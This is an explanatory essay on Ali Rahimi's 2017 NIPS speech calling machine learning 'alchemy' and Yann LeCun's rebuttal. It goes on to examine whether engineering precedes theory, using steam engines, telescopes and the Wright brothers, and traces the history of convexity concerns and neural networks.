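# Yann LeCun's reply to Ali Rahimi's "alchemy" talk

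## What Rahimi said and what LeCun answered

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told machine learning's largest annual conference that the field had "become alchemy". Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied on Facebook the next day that the word was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. They disagreed about whether machine learning researchers understood their own tools.

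The conference was NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), which changed its name to NeurIPS in 2018. It had grown very fast. Synced's *NIPS* (2017), a news report from the meeting in Long Beach, California, gave a record attendance of 8,000 and said 679 of 3,240 papers had been accepted. Each year the conference also awards a prize to a paper from roughly ten years earlier that has had "a significant impact on our research community", according to NeurIPS's *Test of Time Award* (2018). In 2017 the committee chose a 2007 paper by Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, written when Rahimi worked at Intel's research lab in Seattle and Recht at Caltech. Rahimi gave the acceptance speech for both of them. The NeurIPS (2017) programme allotted it twenty minutes, starting at 9:50 a.m. on Tuesday 5 December.

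LeCun had spent much of his career on the methods Rahimi criticised. He was a main developer of convolutional neural networks, the kind most used for images, and he later shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on neural networks. In *Machine Learning*, a podcast series on the field's history, Mitchell introduces him as a professor at New York University and executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

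### Neural networks, kernels and random features

A neural network is a model made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function before passing the result to the next layer. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. To train one, a researcher picks a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and then runs gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to the weights that would reduce the loss fastest.

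Whether this procedure finds a good solution depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is convex, any point that is lowest in its neighbourhood is lowest overall. The losses of multilayer neural networks are not convex, and there is no general guarantee that gradient descent on them will find a good solution.

Kernel methods avoid that difficulty. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples and adding up the weighted scores. The best-known example, the support vector machine (SVM), has a convex loss. But training is slow because it involves comparing the examples with one another. Rahimi and Recht estimate in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, the paper that won the award, that training a nonlinear SVM on half a million examples might take days on the most powerful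 workstation.

They replaced the kernel with a list of random functions. In the main version, each function projects the input onto a randomly drawn direction and takes a cosine or sine of the result. If the directions are drawn from the probability distribution given by the kernel's Fourier transform, multiplying the lists for x and y entry by entry and averaging gives approximately k(x, y). A fast linear model trained on the lists then approximates the kernel machine. On a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 examples, an exact SVM took 44 hours and reached 2.2% error. A variant using random grids instead of cosines reached the same error in 25 minutes, but the cosine version had 11.6% error.

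### The speech

Rahimi and Recht posted the text of the speech on Recht's blog under the title *Reflections on Random Kitchen Sinks*. Most of its first half is reminiscence. They admit there that when they began the work, deep learning had just returned to NIPS, and they wanted to stop the hype around it by showing that something much simpler would scale.

The story then turns to a gap in Rahimi and Recht's own paper. They had proved that random features approximate a kernel, but the proof called for far more features than they needed in practice, so it did not explain how well the method worked. For a single pair of inputs, the paper bounds the probability of an error of ε or more by 2·exp(−Dε²/2), where D is the number of features. Getting within 0.01 with 95% confidence requires about 74,000 features under that bound, but the experiments with cosines used between 50 and 5,000.

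Rahimi credited the "NIPS rigor police" with keeping him and Recht honest about the gap. This was his name for a handful of learning theorists whose hard questions authors at the conference used to dread. The follow-up paper, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (Rahimi and Recht, 2008), drops the requirement that the random functions imitate a kernel. It treats the model as a shallow neural network with random weights and bounds its test error directly, in terms of the size of the dataset and the number of random functions. "As aggravating as the NIPS rigor police were, I miss them", Rahimi said on stage, wishing for them to come back.

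Rahimi said that "alchemy worked", so the comparison was not simply an insult. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) lists his examples, which include metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and modern science had to throw out most of their theories before it could begin. Rahimi thought machine learning was now in a similar state, with real successes but little reliable knowledge of what produced them.

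Rahimi told the audience, "If you are building photo sharing systems, alchemy is OK." But he worried that the field was now building systems that govern health care, mediate civic debate and influence elections, and he wanted those to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

Rahimi's main example of a tool used without understanding was batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals passing between a network's layers. It speeds up training, and by 2017 practitioners used it almost everywhere. Its inventors had said it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the way the inputs to one layer keep changing as the layers before it learn. Rahimi asked his listeners whether they would like to see evidence that the technique does this, and to know why doing it should help and what internal covariate shift is. He accepted that people use things they don't understand,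 and said he had flown to the conference with only a vague idea of how an airplane works, but he thought it better to build on parts that people understand well.

Others shared this particular complaint. The following summer Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), used the same case to show how a speculative explanation hardens into fact, and quoted a later paper that called the internal covariate shift problem "well-known". (They quoted speculative passages from Steinhardt's own papers as well.)

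Rahimi's remarks on batch normalization came out harsher on stage than he and Recht had planned. On 11 December 2017, they explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that Rahimi had skipped the sentence "But it works amazingly well in practice" out of "stage panic".

### The case against gradient descent

Rahimi spent a good part of the speech on gradient descent. He suggested that many in the audience had built a network from scratch, watched it fail to train and blamed themselves, when the problem might have been the optimizer. He supported this with a demonstration small enough for anyone to repeat.

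The demonstration uses a two-layer network with no nonlinear functions, which multiplies an input x by a matrix W₂ and then by a matrix W₁. The targets are y = Ax, where A is a fixed matrix. The training loss is the average of ‖W₁W₂x − Ax‖². Since W₁W₂ can equal A exactly, the lowest possible loss is zero, and the task amounts to splitting a known matrix into two factors.

The problem should be hard because A is badly conditioned. A matrix's condition number is the ratio of the most it stretches any input to the least. When this ratio is large, the loss resembles a long ravine with steep sides and an almost flat floor. Gradient descent has to take small steps to avoid overshooting on the sides, so it makes very little progress along the floor.

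Rahimi and Recht's released code, *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum*, uses six-dimensional inputs and ten-dimensional outputs. It runs plain gradient descent and Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step for each weight separately, at four step sizes each. After 3,000 steps the loss has dropped by a few orders of magnitude without reaching zero. More data does not help, because the obstacle is the optimization. For contrast, the notebook includes the Levenberg–Marquardt method, an older algorithm that solves a small least-squares problem at every step to choose the change in both matrices together.

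In the speech the condition number was 10²⁰. A colleague told Rahimi and Recht that this seemed high. It is, because ordinary double-precision arithmetic carries only about 16 decimal digits, according to *Numerical accuracy* (2026), part of the documentation for the machine learning library PyTorch. Rahimi and Recht tried again with 10⁵ and reported similar behaviour.

That correction may be weaker than it sounds. The notebook builds A by taking a random matrix with ten rows and multiplying the rows by evenly spaced factors, from 1 up to the chosen condition number. Whatever number is chosen, nine of the ten rows differ in scale by a factor of nine at most, and the true condition number of A is typically a few tens. If the original demonstration built A in the same way, that would explain why going from 10²⁰ to 10⁵ changed little. The curves would still show gradient descent falling short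 on a toy problem, but bad conditioning of the target would not be the reason.

Later theory suggests that gradient descent is slow rather than stopped, at least under suitable conditions. *Gradient descent with identity initialization* (2018) proves that, for one well-behaved class of target matrices and a particular starting point, gradient descent on a deep linear network reaches the target in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the condition number. For some symmetric targets with a negative eigenvalue, the same kind of algorithm never reaches the target. In *Linear Convergence of Gradient Descent for Finite Width Over-parametrized Linear Networks*, Xu, Min and colleagues treat the two-layer case with much more general starting points and derive a geometric rate at which the error shrinks. "Does not find a minimum in 3,000 steps" is therefore a safer description of the demonstration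 than the notebook's title.

Rahimi's other charge was that training is fragile, and he gave three examples. One came from a man identified only as Boris, whose training run broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers. The other two came from the public list of reported problems for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. Boris's case turned out to be an ordinary bug. The new rounding procedure changed Adam's β₂ setting, normally 0.999, to 1, an invalid value that led to divisions by zero. The addendum conceded that the fault was in the software, not the algorithm.

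They stood by the two TensorFlow reports, in which adding the same numbers in a different order sent gradient descent to a very different solution. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the last digits of a sum, but one would hope a trained model did not depend on those digits.

Rahimi and Recht also argue more generally in the addendum that practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent, or a relative such as Adam, can fit it. The networks that remain in use therefore suit that method, and an optimizer that reduces training error faster can then do worse on new data. Rahimi and Recht took this as a reason not to credit gradient descent with any special ability to learn.

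### LeCun's post

LeCun replied to the general charge and did not address the demonstration or batch normalization. Synced dates his reply to the day after the talk, which makes it 6 December. That fits with *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post by the researcher Ferenc Huszár, which is dated 7 December and already discusses the "rebuttal".

LeCun's reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, survives in copies outside Facebook. One is on a Georgia Tech web page, and a GitHub user saved another with the same wording on 12 December 2017. LeCun began by calling the talk entertaining and well delivered, but said he fundamentally disagreed with its message. His claims follow in the order he made them.

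1. **The label is insulting, but above all it is wrong.** LeCun took the main message to be that current practice in machine learning is akin to alchemy, and he took the complaint behind it to be a lack of understanding, chiefly theoretical, of the methods in use.

2. **Understanding is good, and so is invention.** Understanding, "theoretical or otherwise", is the very purpose of many people at NIPS. Inventing new methods, new techniques and "yes, new tricks" is another important goal.

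3. **Artifacts nearly always come before the theory that explains them.** He gave a list running from the telescope to the computer, and a reason. Theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and a complex one will not attract them until it has practical importance.

4. **The criticism is dangerous.** The same attitude, he wrote, had led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because their non-convex losses came with no guarantee of convergence. Researchers turned to "provable" convex methods, to "glorified template matching" and even to "1957-style random feature methods", the last a dig at the paper that had just won the award. He compared them to someone who hunts for lost car keys under a street light, knowing that the keys are somewhere else.

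5. **Critics should repair the theory themselves.** LeCun agreed that the field needs better understanding of its methods. But to insult a community for not having it yet is, he wrote, like criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot or Helmholtz, who worked on the physics of heat and energy. He mentioned the workshops he had helped to run at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, to bring theorists and deep learning researchers together, with another due in February 2018. Then he addressed Rahimi by name: "fix it". And he denied that the old NIPS, with its "theoretically correct" methods, had been a better place.

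About six hours later, Rahimi answered in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He thanked LeCun for a thoughtful reaction and said that the problem was one of teaching, not theory.

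## Does engineering come before theory?

LeCun defended unexplained methods with an argument from history, which has four steps:

1. Engineers have almost always built a thing before anyone had the theory that explains it.
2. The reason is that theorists choose simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it has practical importance.
3. Deep learning is at the stage where the thing works and the theory has not caught up.
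4. So criticizing its practitioners for lacking a theory is like criticizing Watt for not being Carnot.

Lemire had already made the same case in a 2015 blog post, *Theory lags practice*, using the example of Watt and thermodynamics. He concluded that anyone who wants to invent something new must be willing to work where theory no longer applies. Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award with LeCun, replied that he had seen this first-hand in deep learning.

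### LeCun's five examples

The table gives dates for each artifact LeCun named and for the theory he paired with it (or the nearest specific work). The last column adds a relevant theory that came earlier.

| Artifact | Theory LeCun had in mind | Relevant theory that already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope, 1608 | Kepler on systems of lenses, 1611 | Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham on refraction, 2nd and 11th centuries |
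| Steam engine, 1712 | Carnot on heat engines, 1824 | Torricelli and Guericke on air pressure and vacuum, 1640s–1650s |
| Airplane, 1903 | Theory of lift, 1902–1918 | Equations of fluid motion, 1750s–1840s |
| Radio, 1890s | Shannon's information theory, 1948 | Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, 1865 |
| Electronic computer, 1940s | Computer science as a discipline, 1960s | Turing on computable numbers, 1936 |

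LeCun is right about all five examples if one accepts how he pairs inventions with theories, although the two overlap somewhat for the airplane. With other pairings, he is wrong about at least two.

The steam engine fits LeCun's claim best. Thomas Newcomen filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it, so that the steam condensed and atmospheric pressure drove the piston down. This required no theory of heat. More than a century later Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, showed that the best possible efficiency of such an engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. Engine builders had not found this limit by trial and error. In modern terms it is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C can turn at most about 21% of its heat into work.

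The telescope also came before its theory, but by a much shorter time. According to Harvard Magazine's *Neural-Network Pioneer Yann LeCun on AI and Physics*, LeCun argued in a 2019 lecture at Harvard that Galileo used the telescope long before scientists understood optics. Galileo discovered Jupiter's moons in January 1610, about a year before Johannes Kepler explained how pairs of lenses form an image. The exact law of refraction was not published until 1637. Kepler's theory immediately led him to a design with a wider field of view. But theory also misled Isaac Newton, who concluded from his work on colours that lens telescopes would always blur them. Eighteenth-century opticians proved him wrong by combining two kinds of glass.

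With radio, by contrast, the physics came about thirty years before the engineering. James Clerk Maxwell's theory, which is needed to explain why a radio works, predicted electromagnetic waves in 1865. Heinrich Hertz produced the waves in his laboratory in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi began sending messages with them in the mid-1890s. Information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, came after radio, but it describes how much data a noisy channel can carry, not why a radio works.

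With computers, some of the theory came before the engineering and some came after. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that could carry out any computation, given the right instructions, and proved that some problems are beyond every such machine. Electronic computers came several years later, but the builders of ENIAC, finished in 1945, were mainly engineers who wanted to calculate artillery tables faster. The theory of how much time and memory a computation needs dates mostly from the 1960s onward.

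These exceptions weaken LeCun's generalization more than they weaken his explanation that theorists prefer simple phenomena. Neither Maxwell nor Turing was trying to explain a machine that already worked, whereas Carnot studied the steam engine because he saw how much it had done for British industry. So one would expect theory to come first when a few equations capture the phenomenon, and the artifact to come first when they don't, as with the steam engine or a trained network with billions of weights.

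The history is weaker as a forecast of when, or whether, theory will follow an invention. Kepler's theory of the telescope took three years, while the theory of heat engines took 112. A list of successful inventions also leaves out practices that never acquired a theory because they did not work, such as trying to make gold from lead.

### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

The airplane deserves a closer look, because its inventors had to proceed without a usable theory and did not rely on trial and error alone. In their simplest form, the equations of fluid motion wrongly predicted that a body moving steadily through air meets no resistance. Wilbur and Orville Wright worked instead from a formula and published tables:

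L = k · S · V² · C

Here L is the lift, S the wing's area, V the airspeed, C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant for the pressure of moving air.

In 1901 the brothers' glider produced about a third of the lift they expected. That autumn they built a wind tunnel six feet long and measured the lift and drag of up to 200 small metal wings, comparing them to find the effect of features such as curvature and the ratio of length to width. From their glider measurements they worked out that k was about 0.0033. Engineers had been using 0.005, which overstated lift by half. The brothers designed their next glider from the new tables, and it flew well.

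The Wrights' wind tunnel tests are a good example of the "simple experiments" that Rahimi wanted. In his answer to LeCun, he complained that researchers discuss "entire models working as a whole" and not "small building blocks", and the Wrights tested wings by themselves. But Rahimi also wanted results that newcomers could learn from, and the Wrights shared their tables with Octave Chanute, a fellow enthusiast, without publishing them at the time. The tests support Rahimi on the value of studying the parts, but they also support LeCun's point that engineering can come before theory, because the Wrights had no theory of lift to guide them.

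Small experiments are useful only if larger systems behave the same way. *Position*, a 2025 conference paper, argues that much recent work explains isolated curiosities of deep learning that, on present evidence, rarely appear in real applications.

### Watt, Carnot and exploding boilers

Even if theory always came later, people would not necessarily be wrong to ask for it. LeCun granted this and objected to blaming the field for not having it yet. But his comparison overstates what Rahimi asked for, which was closer to what Watt had done himself than to Carnot's general theory of heat engines.

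In the 1760s Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, used a small model of Newcomen's engine to measure where the steam went. Much of it went into reheating the cylinder, which cold water cooled at every stroke. Watt therefore condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot, which roughly doubled the engine's fuel efficiency.

Sometimes people could not wait for the theory. American steamboats often exploded. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimate that in 1830 explosions on the western rivers killed 1.15 people per million person-miles travelled. That year the US Treasury agreed to pay the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to investigate them. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the federal government had never before funded private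 research.

The institute built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one, fitted them with instruments and tested the popular explanations. The more water the experimenters added to an overheated boiler, the further the pressure fell, although one respected engineer had held that the water would turn instantly into explosive steam. In an abandoned quarry, they burst a boiler by raising the pressure gradually, which steamboat men had believed was impossible without a sudden rise. They did not need Carnot's theory for any of this, and few people had read it.

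It is less clear how much the experiments helped. Explosions fell from about 0.02 per million person-miles in the mid-1830s to about 0.01 in the 1840s and 0.002 in the late 1850s. Langlois and colleagues credit part of this to anonymous mechanics who made many small improvements, and part to devices such as a pump that kept feeding the boilers while a boat was docked. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and confusion about the causes lasted until the Commissioner of Patents circulated long extracts in 1849. Even so, Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. Tinkering and asking for explanations before the science was mature both worked here.

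*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) uses a British boiler explosion to argue that AI safety needs theory. In Hoogland's account, the explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, and a parliamentary committee then recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. But those recommendations predate thermodynamics by decades, so the story also shows how much practical precautions can achieve without that theory.

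### LeCun's restatement and Gilbert's objection

LeCun returned to the argument on 22 February 2019, at an event in Princeton called "Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?". The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora, who convened the event, opened it with an introduction to the "alchemy" controversy. The agenda, the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019), includes an abstract of LeCun's lecture. In it, he kept the five examples but softened his claim about the airplane, writing that aerodynamics "largely followed" it. He also separated building deep learning systems, which he regarded as partly engineering, from understanding them, which he called a kind of "physical science".

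LeCun's two main points were that empiricism is legitimate but inefficient, and that the challenge is to develop the equivalent of thermodynamics for learning and intelligence. Even a purely conceptual theory "would greatly accelerate progress", he wrote, although general theories have limited practical implications. One part of the recording of his *The Epistemology of Deep Learning* is titled "Theory is Good, Because it Makes Empiricism Efficient". This moved him closer to Rahimi, as he had not said in 2017 that the lack of theory was slowing the field down.

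The quarrel resumed in 2023, when the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert told VentureBeat that AI was alchemy and not science. LeCun wrote on social media that some people who credit theory with "magical properties" will "readily dismiss bona fide engineering and empirical science as alchemy", and linked to his 2019 lecture. VentureBeat could not tell whether he was responding to Gilbert's comments.

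Gilbert answered that LeCun's comparisons fail because engineers built the telescope, the steam engine and the airplane on natural science they already understood. He said the same theory covers damming a stream and damming a river, whereas large language models "are bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate".

This claim is too strong as history. It fits radio, but nobody had a correct account of heat when Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712. Engineering theory also doesn't always carry over to larger structures. The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge, which was unusually slender for its length, shook apart in the wind in 1940.

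Gilbert's point about language models is stronger. Watt knew what each part of his engine was for because he had put it there, but engineers do not design the internal workings of a trained network part by part. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in May 2023 that "what we build is a process which builds the thing", and he too compared training to alchemy.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a work of philosophy, quotes LeCun's list of examples and sides with Rahimi for the further reason that developers present a system's outputs as meaningful without a theory that justifies doing so. Even a complete account of how training works might not provide that justification.

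### Has the theory followed?

Shortly before the 2017 dispute, theorists suffered a setback when a 2016 paper by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, the subject of the essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, showed that ordinary networks can fit training images with random labels. Classical theory explains a model's success on new data by limits on what the model can fit. A network that can memorize random labels has few such limits, so the theory could not explain why networks trained on real labels succeed on new data. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Zachary Lipton judged that theory had still not caught up with the deep learning of 2014.

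Other theorists took the steam engine as their model. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) introduces its approach with a line by Carnot about steam navigation, jokingly presented as a comment on deep learning. Simon, Kunin and colleagues went further in April 2026 with *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a theory is emerging, name it "learning mechanics" and cite steam and flight as precedents. They add that deep learning has an advantage over most sciences because researchers can record every weight and gradient during training. They see complexity as the obstacle.

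Some of their evidence comes from cases that theorists can solve exactly. These include linear networks of the kind Rahimi used in his demonstration. Given suitable inputs and starting weights, training splits into independent components. In suitable units, the strength u of each component follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where s is the strength of that component in the target. It grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. Strong components therefore come first, and one that is ten times weaker takes roughly ten times as long. This result dates from 2014, three years before the speech.

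Other results concern infinitely wide networks. In one version of this limit, the weights barely change during training, and the network behaves like a kernel method, the kind of model that Rahimi and Recht had worked to speed up. The mathematics is clean, but unlike real networks, such a network does not learn new internal features. Theorists later found a different limit, with smaller output weights, in which the network does learn them.

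A third body of work deals with regularities that researchers first found by measurement, including one in gradient descent. On a simple valley with loss ½λx², a step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, so the process diverges once the curvature λ exceeds 2/η. When researchers train real networks on the full dataset at every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. Later work explains that it stops rising because the weights drift towards flatter ground as they bounce between the valley's walls. Theorists can now predict the path of the weights closely in such cases. They have had less success with scaling laws, which describe the regular fall in a model's error as its size, data and computing power grow. Nobody can yet reliably predict the rates from first principles in realistic settings.

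The most practical result is a method called maximal update parameterization, which takes settings that engineers choose before training, such as the step size, and rescales them with a network's width. Engineers can then tune a small model and reuse the values on a large one. Simon and colleagues also cite similarities between networks of different designs. For example, two kinds of image generator can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests a common explanation.

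Even so, they write that training and applying large models "remains more alchemy than science", and that theory plays little role in daily practice.

*Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response, accepts that there will be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer calls the applications weak, with the main exception of the rescaling method, but adds that one can also derive this method by experiment or from a simple toy model. Engineers had told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind did not help them with large language models. Learning mechanics also does not try to find the algorithm that any particular network has learned.

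The reviewer partly recanted in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After reading more of the work behind the rescaling method, the reviewer accepted that it belonged to a tradition with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions. But the reviewer still described as "far from established" a theory that explains why large networks do well on new data, why particular designs work and which features the networks learn.

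*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further than LeCun and argues that practice may outpace theory permanently. It cites Shannon, who in 1948 defined the entropy of language through guessing the next letter. For the next seventy years, no theory predicted that training a machine on a vast scale to guess the next word fragment would produce reasoning. This is good evidence that theorists can miss what their own ideas make possible, but it does not show that theory will never catch up, as thermodynamics eventually did with the steam engine.

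In *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher in the area who is sympathetic to the 2026 paper says they have a good grasp of how the common training algorithms change a network's weights, but don't quite understand how this connects to why the trained network works on new data.

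## Did the demand for theory hold back neural networks?

LeCun's other main argument was that asking for theory can do harm. He thought it had done so when researchers gave up neural networks because training them was not guaranteed to converge.

LeCun did not say which years he meant, but judging from his interview with Mitchell, neural networks were neglected from roughly the mid-1990s to the late 2000s. They had become popular in the second half of the 1980s, when researchers adopted backpropagation, an efficient way of computing the gradient for every layer. By 1998, LeCun recalled, "everybody in the community had lost interest". Interest began to revive around 2007.

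Neural networks had already gone through one such period, from the late 1960s to the early 1980s. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) says that the "symbolic" school of AI, which worked with explicit symbols and rules, long "mocked and ostracized" neural networks. In the 1990s the competition came from inside machine learning, mainly from kernel methods and probabilistic graphical models.

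### What convexity guarantees

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A very small neural network is enough to break this rule. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, and the task is to return the input unchanged. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²

L is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1). If L were convex, it could not be above zero at their midpoint, (0, 0), but it equals 1 there, so L is not convex.

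Gradient descent still works from almost anywhere. A step of size η changes the weights as follows:

w₁ → w₁ + 2η(1 − w₁w₂)w₂
w₂ → w₂ + 2η(1 − w₁w₂)w₁

Adding and subtracting these lines shows that each step multiplies the sum of the weights by 1 + 2η(1 − w₁w₂) and their difference by 1 − 2η(1 − w₁w₂). While the product w₁w₂ is below 1, the sum grows in size and the difference shrinks. From (0.5, −0.4), with η = 0.1, the first step raises the sum from 0.1 to 0.124 and cuts the difference from 0.9 to 0.684. Eventually both weights are positive and their product approaches 1. If the steps are small, training fails only when the starting weights add up to exactly zero, which almost never happens with a random start. From (0.5, −0.5), for example, the weights approach (0, 0), where the gradient vanishes.

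Training can therefore succeed with a non-convex loss, but the general guarantee no longer applies and each kind of network needs its own argument. Nobody had such an argument for large networks, and the guarantee was still missing well after the revival. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (2015) contrasts deep learning with logistic regression, a simple convex classifier that is sure to converge. Its author knew of no proof that a network with a bad starting point would improve rather than get stuck.

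### Template matching and the perceptron

The loss becomes convex again if the first layer is fixed instead of trained. With w₁ fixed at 0.5, the loss above becomes (0.5w₂ − 1)², a parabola with a single lowest point at w₂ = 2. Support vector machines and random features both do this on a larger scale, which explains LeCun's two criticisms of them.

An SVM bases its prediction on

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

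where k is the kernel and the xᵢ are training examples. Each example is a template, and training sets only the weights αᵢ and the offset b. LeCun had been calling kernel methods "glorified template matching" for years. In slides titled *End-to-End Learning* (2008), he described them as very useful but not a route to the layered models he thought AI needed.

The year 1957 is a reference to the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early learning machine. LeCun's slides for a 2007 talk, *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, describe the perceptron as a fixed or random first layer followed by a trainable second one. Random features have the same structure, and Rahimi and Recht had themselves treated their method as a shallow network with random weights. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the connection to kernels, which was the new idea in the prize-winning paper.

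LeCun's technical objection was that shallow models can in principle approximate any function but may need far too many units to do so. His example was parity, which means deciding whether a string of N bits contains an odd number of ones. A tree of N − 1 XOR gates, each comparing two bits, can do it. The standard two-layer circuit needs 2^(N−1) terms, so 20 bits take 19 gates in the tree but 524,288 terms in the two-layer circuit. The example suggests that depth helps, but it concerns logic circuits, and a two-layer neural network of threshold units can compute parity with about N hidden units. LeCun's better evidence came from experiments on images.

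### "Convexivitis" in 2007

LeCun gave that talk in December 2007, the same year Rahimi and Recht published their random features paper. According to MERLOT's catalogue entry for the recording, he spoke at the NIPS Workshop on Efficient Machine Learning in Whistler, Canada. He told the audience that the NIPS community was suffering from "an acute convexivitis epidemic".

The talk already contained much of his 2017 post. If the evidence suggests something that theory cannot guarantee, LeCun wrote, "it just means the theory is inadequate". He also urged his listeners to look "aggressively" for the missing guarantees, so he was not against theory even at his most impatient. In the year of the talk, NIPS turned down a workshop on deep learning that he and his colleagues had proposed. He told Mitchell that they held a "pirate workshop" with Canadian research money and that hundreds of people came.

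LeCun did not discuss Rahimi's demonstration with a small linear network in 2017, but two of his remarks from 2007 would have made a good reply. The first was that gradient descent is unreliable on small networks, especially those of just the right size for the problem, and that using a much larger network fixes this. The second concerned computation. With a million weights, an algorithm whose work grows with the square of that number needs about a trillion operations per step. That rules out a straightforward use of the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which Rahimi and Recht had included for contrast.

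*Convex Neural Networks*, a 2005 conference paper by Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues, is independent evidence that people held non-convexity against neural networks. It reports that researchers saw non-convexity as "a major disadvantage". As a remedy, it proposes treating training as a convex problem with infinitely many variables and adding hidden units one at a time. Bengio was on LeCun's side, so the paper is not neutral testimony, but it was written at the time.

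LeCun's slides also show that the epidemic had limits. They cite a paper on making SVMs faster and more accurate by giving up convexity. The paper won a best paper award in 2006 at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Speech and handwriting researchers used non-convex models throughout. Those who abandoned neural networks were mostly machine learning researchers, while some people with practical problems kept using them.

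### How well did neural networks work?

LeCun's best example is a machine that read the amounts on cheques. He and his colleagues at AT&T built it around a convolutional network, and banks began using it in 1996, as academic interest in such networks was fading. According to LeCun's slides for a 2018 lecture in Cargèse, the machine read 50% of cheques correctly, rejected 49% and misread 1%, and the errors could be detected later in the process. So when it gave an answer, it was right about 98% of the time. LeCun estimates that it processed 10 to 20% of all cheques written in the United States in the early 2000s. Banks trusted the method with this much money, so it plainly worked, regardless of what anyone could prove about its loss function.

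It is harder to say that neural networks in general were better than their rivals. The 2007 slides compare methods on handwritten digits from the MNIST benchmark and on stereo photographs of objects. The table gives error rates in percent. Where the slides list several convolutional networks, it shows the best one without unsupervised pre-training.

| Task | Plain two-layer network | SVM | Convolutional network |
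|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Digits, with shifted, rotated and stretched copies added to the training set | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Digits, with warped copies added | 0.70 | not listed | 0.40 |
| Objects on plain backgrounds | not listed | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Objects off-centre on cluttered backgrounds | not listed | 43.3 | 7.8 |

On the original digits, the SVM made 20 fewer errors than the plain network on a test set of 10,000. That gap could be chance, but it gave researchers no reason to prefer the network, which was also harder to train. The convolutional network made half as many errors as the SVM. LeCun's claim that the field ignored methods that "empirically work better" is therefore true of convolutional networks on images, but not of neural networks in general. He dated these convolutional results to 2003 and later, so a researcher choosing a method in 1996 could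 not have seen them.

The cluttered photographs show the advantage of learning features most clearly. The SVM failed badly when trained directly on the pixels. But when LeCun's team replaced the last layer of the trained convolutional network with an SVM, the error fell to 5.9%, lower than for either method alone. Convex training worked well for the final decision once the SVM had better inputs, which came from training a non-convex model.

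### Slow computers, small datasets and scarce code

In the table, the plain network's error on digits falls from 1.60% to 0.70% when the same network is trained on more examples, made by warping the existing ones. This fits the explanation of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of backpropagation who later shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton said that computers in the 1990s had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. LeCun told Mitchell that when he arrived at Bell Labs in 1988, about 7,000 images of handwritten digits had seemed "huge".

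Hinton also gave SVMs more credit than LeCun did. In his account, people were drawn to them because they worked well, took less expertise to use and produced repeatable results, as well as for their better theory.

Hinton ended the lecture with a written bet from 1995 between Larry Jackel, who ran the research group at Bell Labs where LeCun worked, and Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of SVMs. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theoretical explanation of why big neural networks worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, though he would also win if he found the explanation himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Jackel was wrong about the explanation, and Vapnik was wrong that people would stop using the networks. Hinton concluded that the obstacle had been practical, not theoretical.

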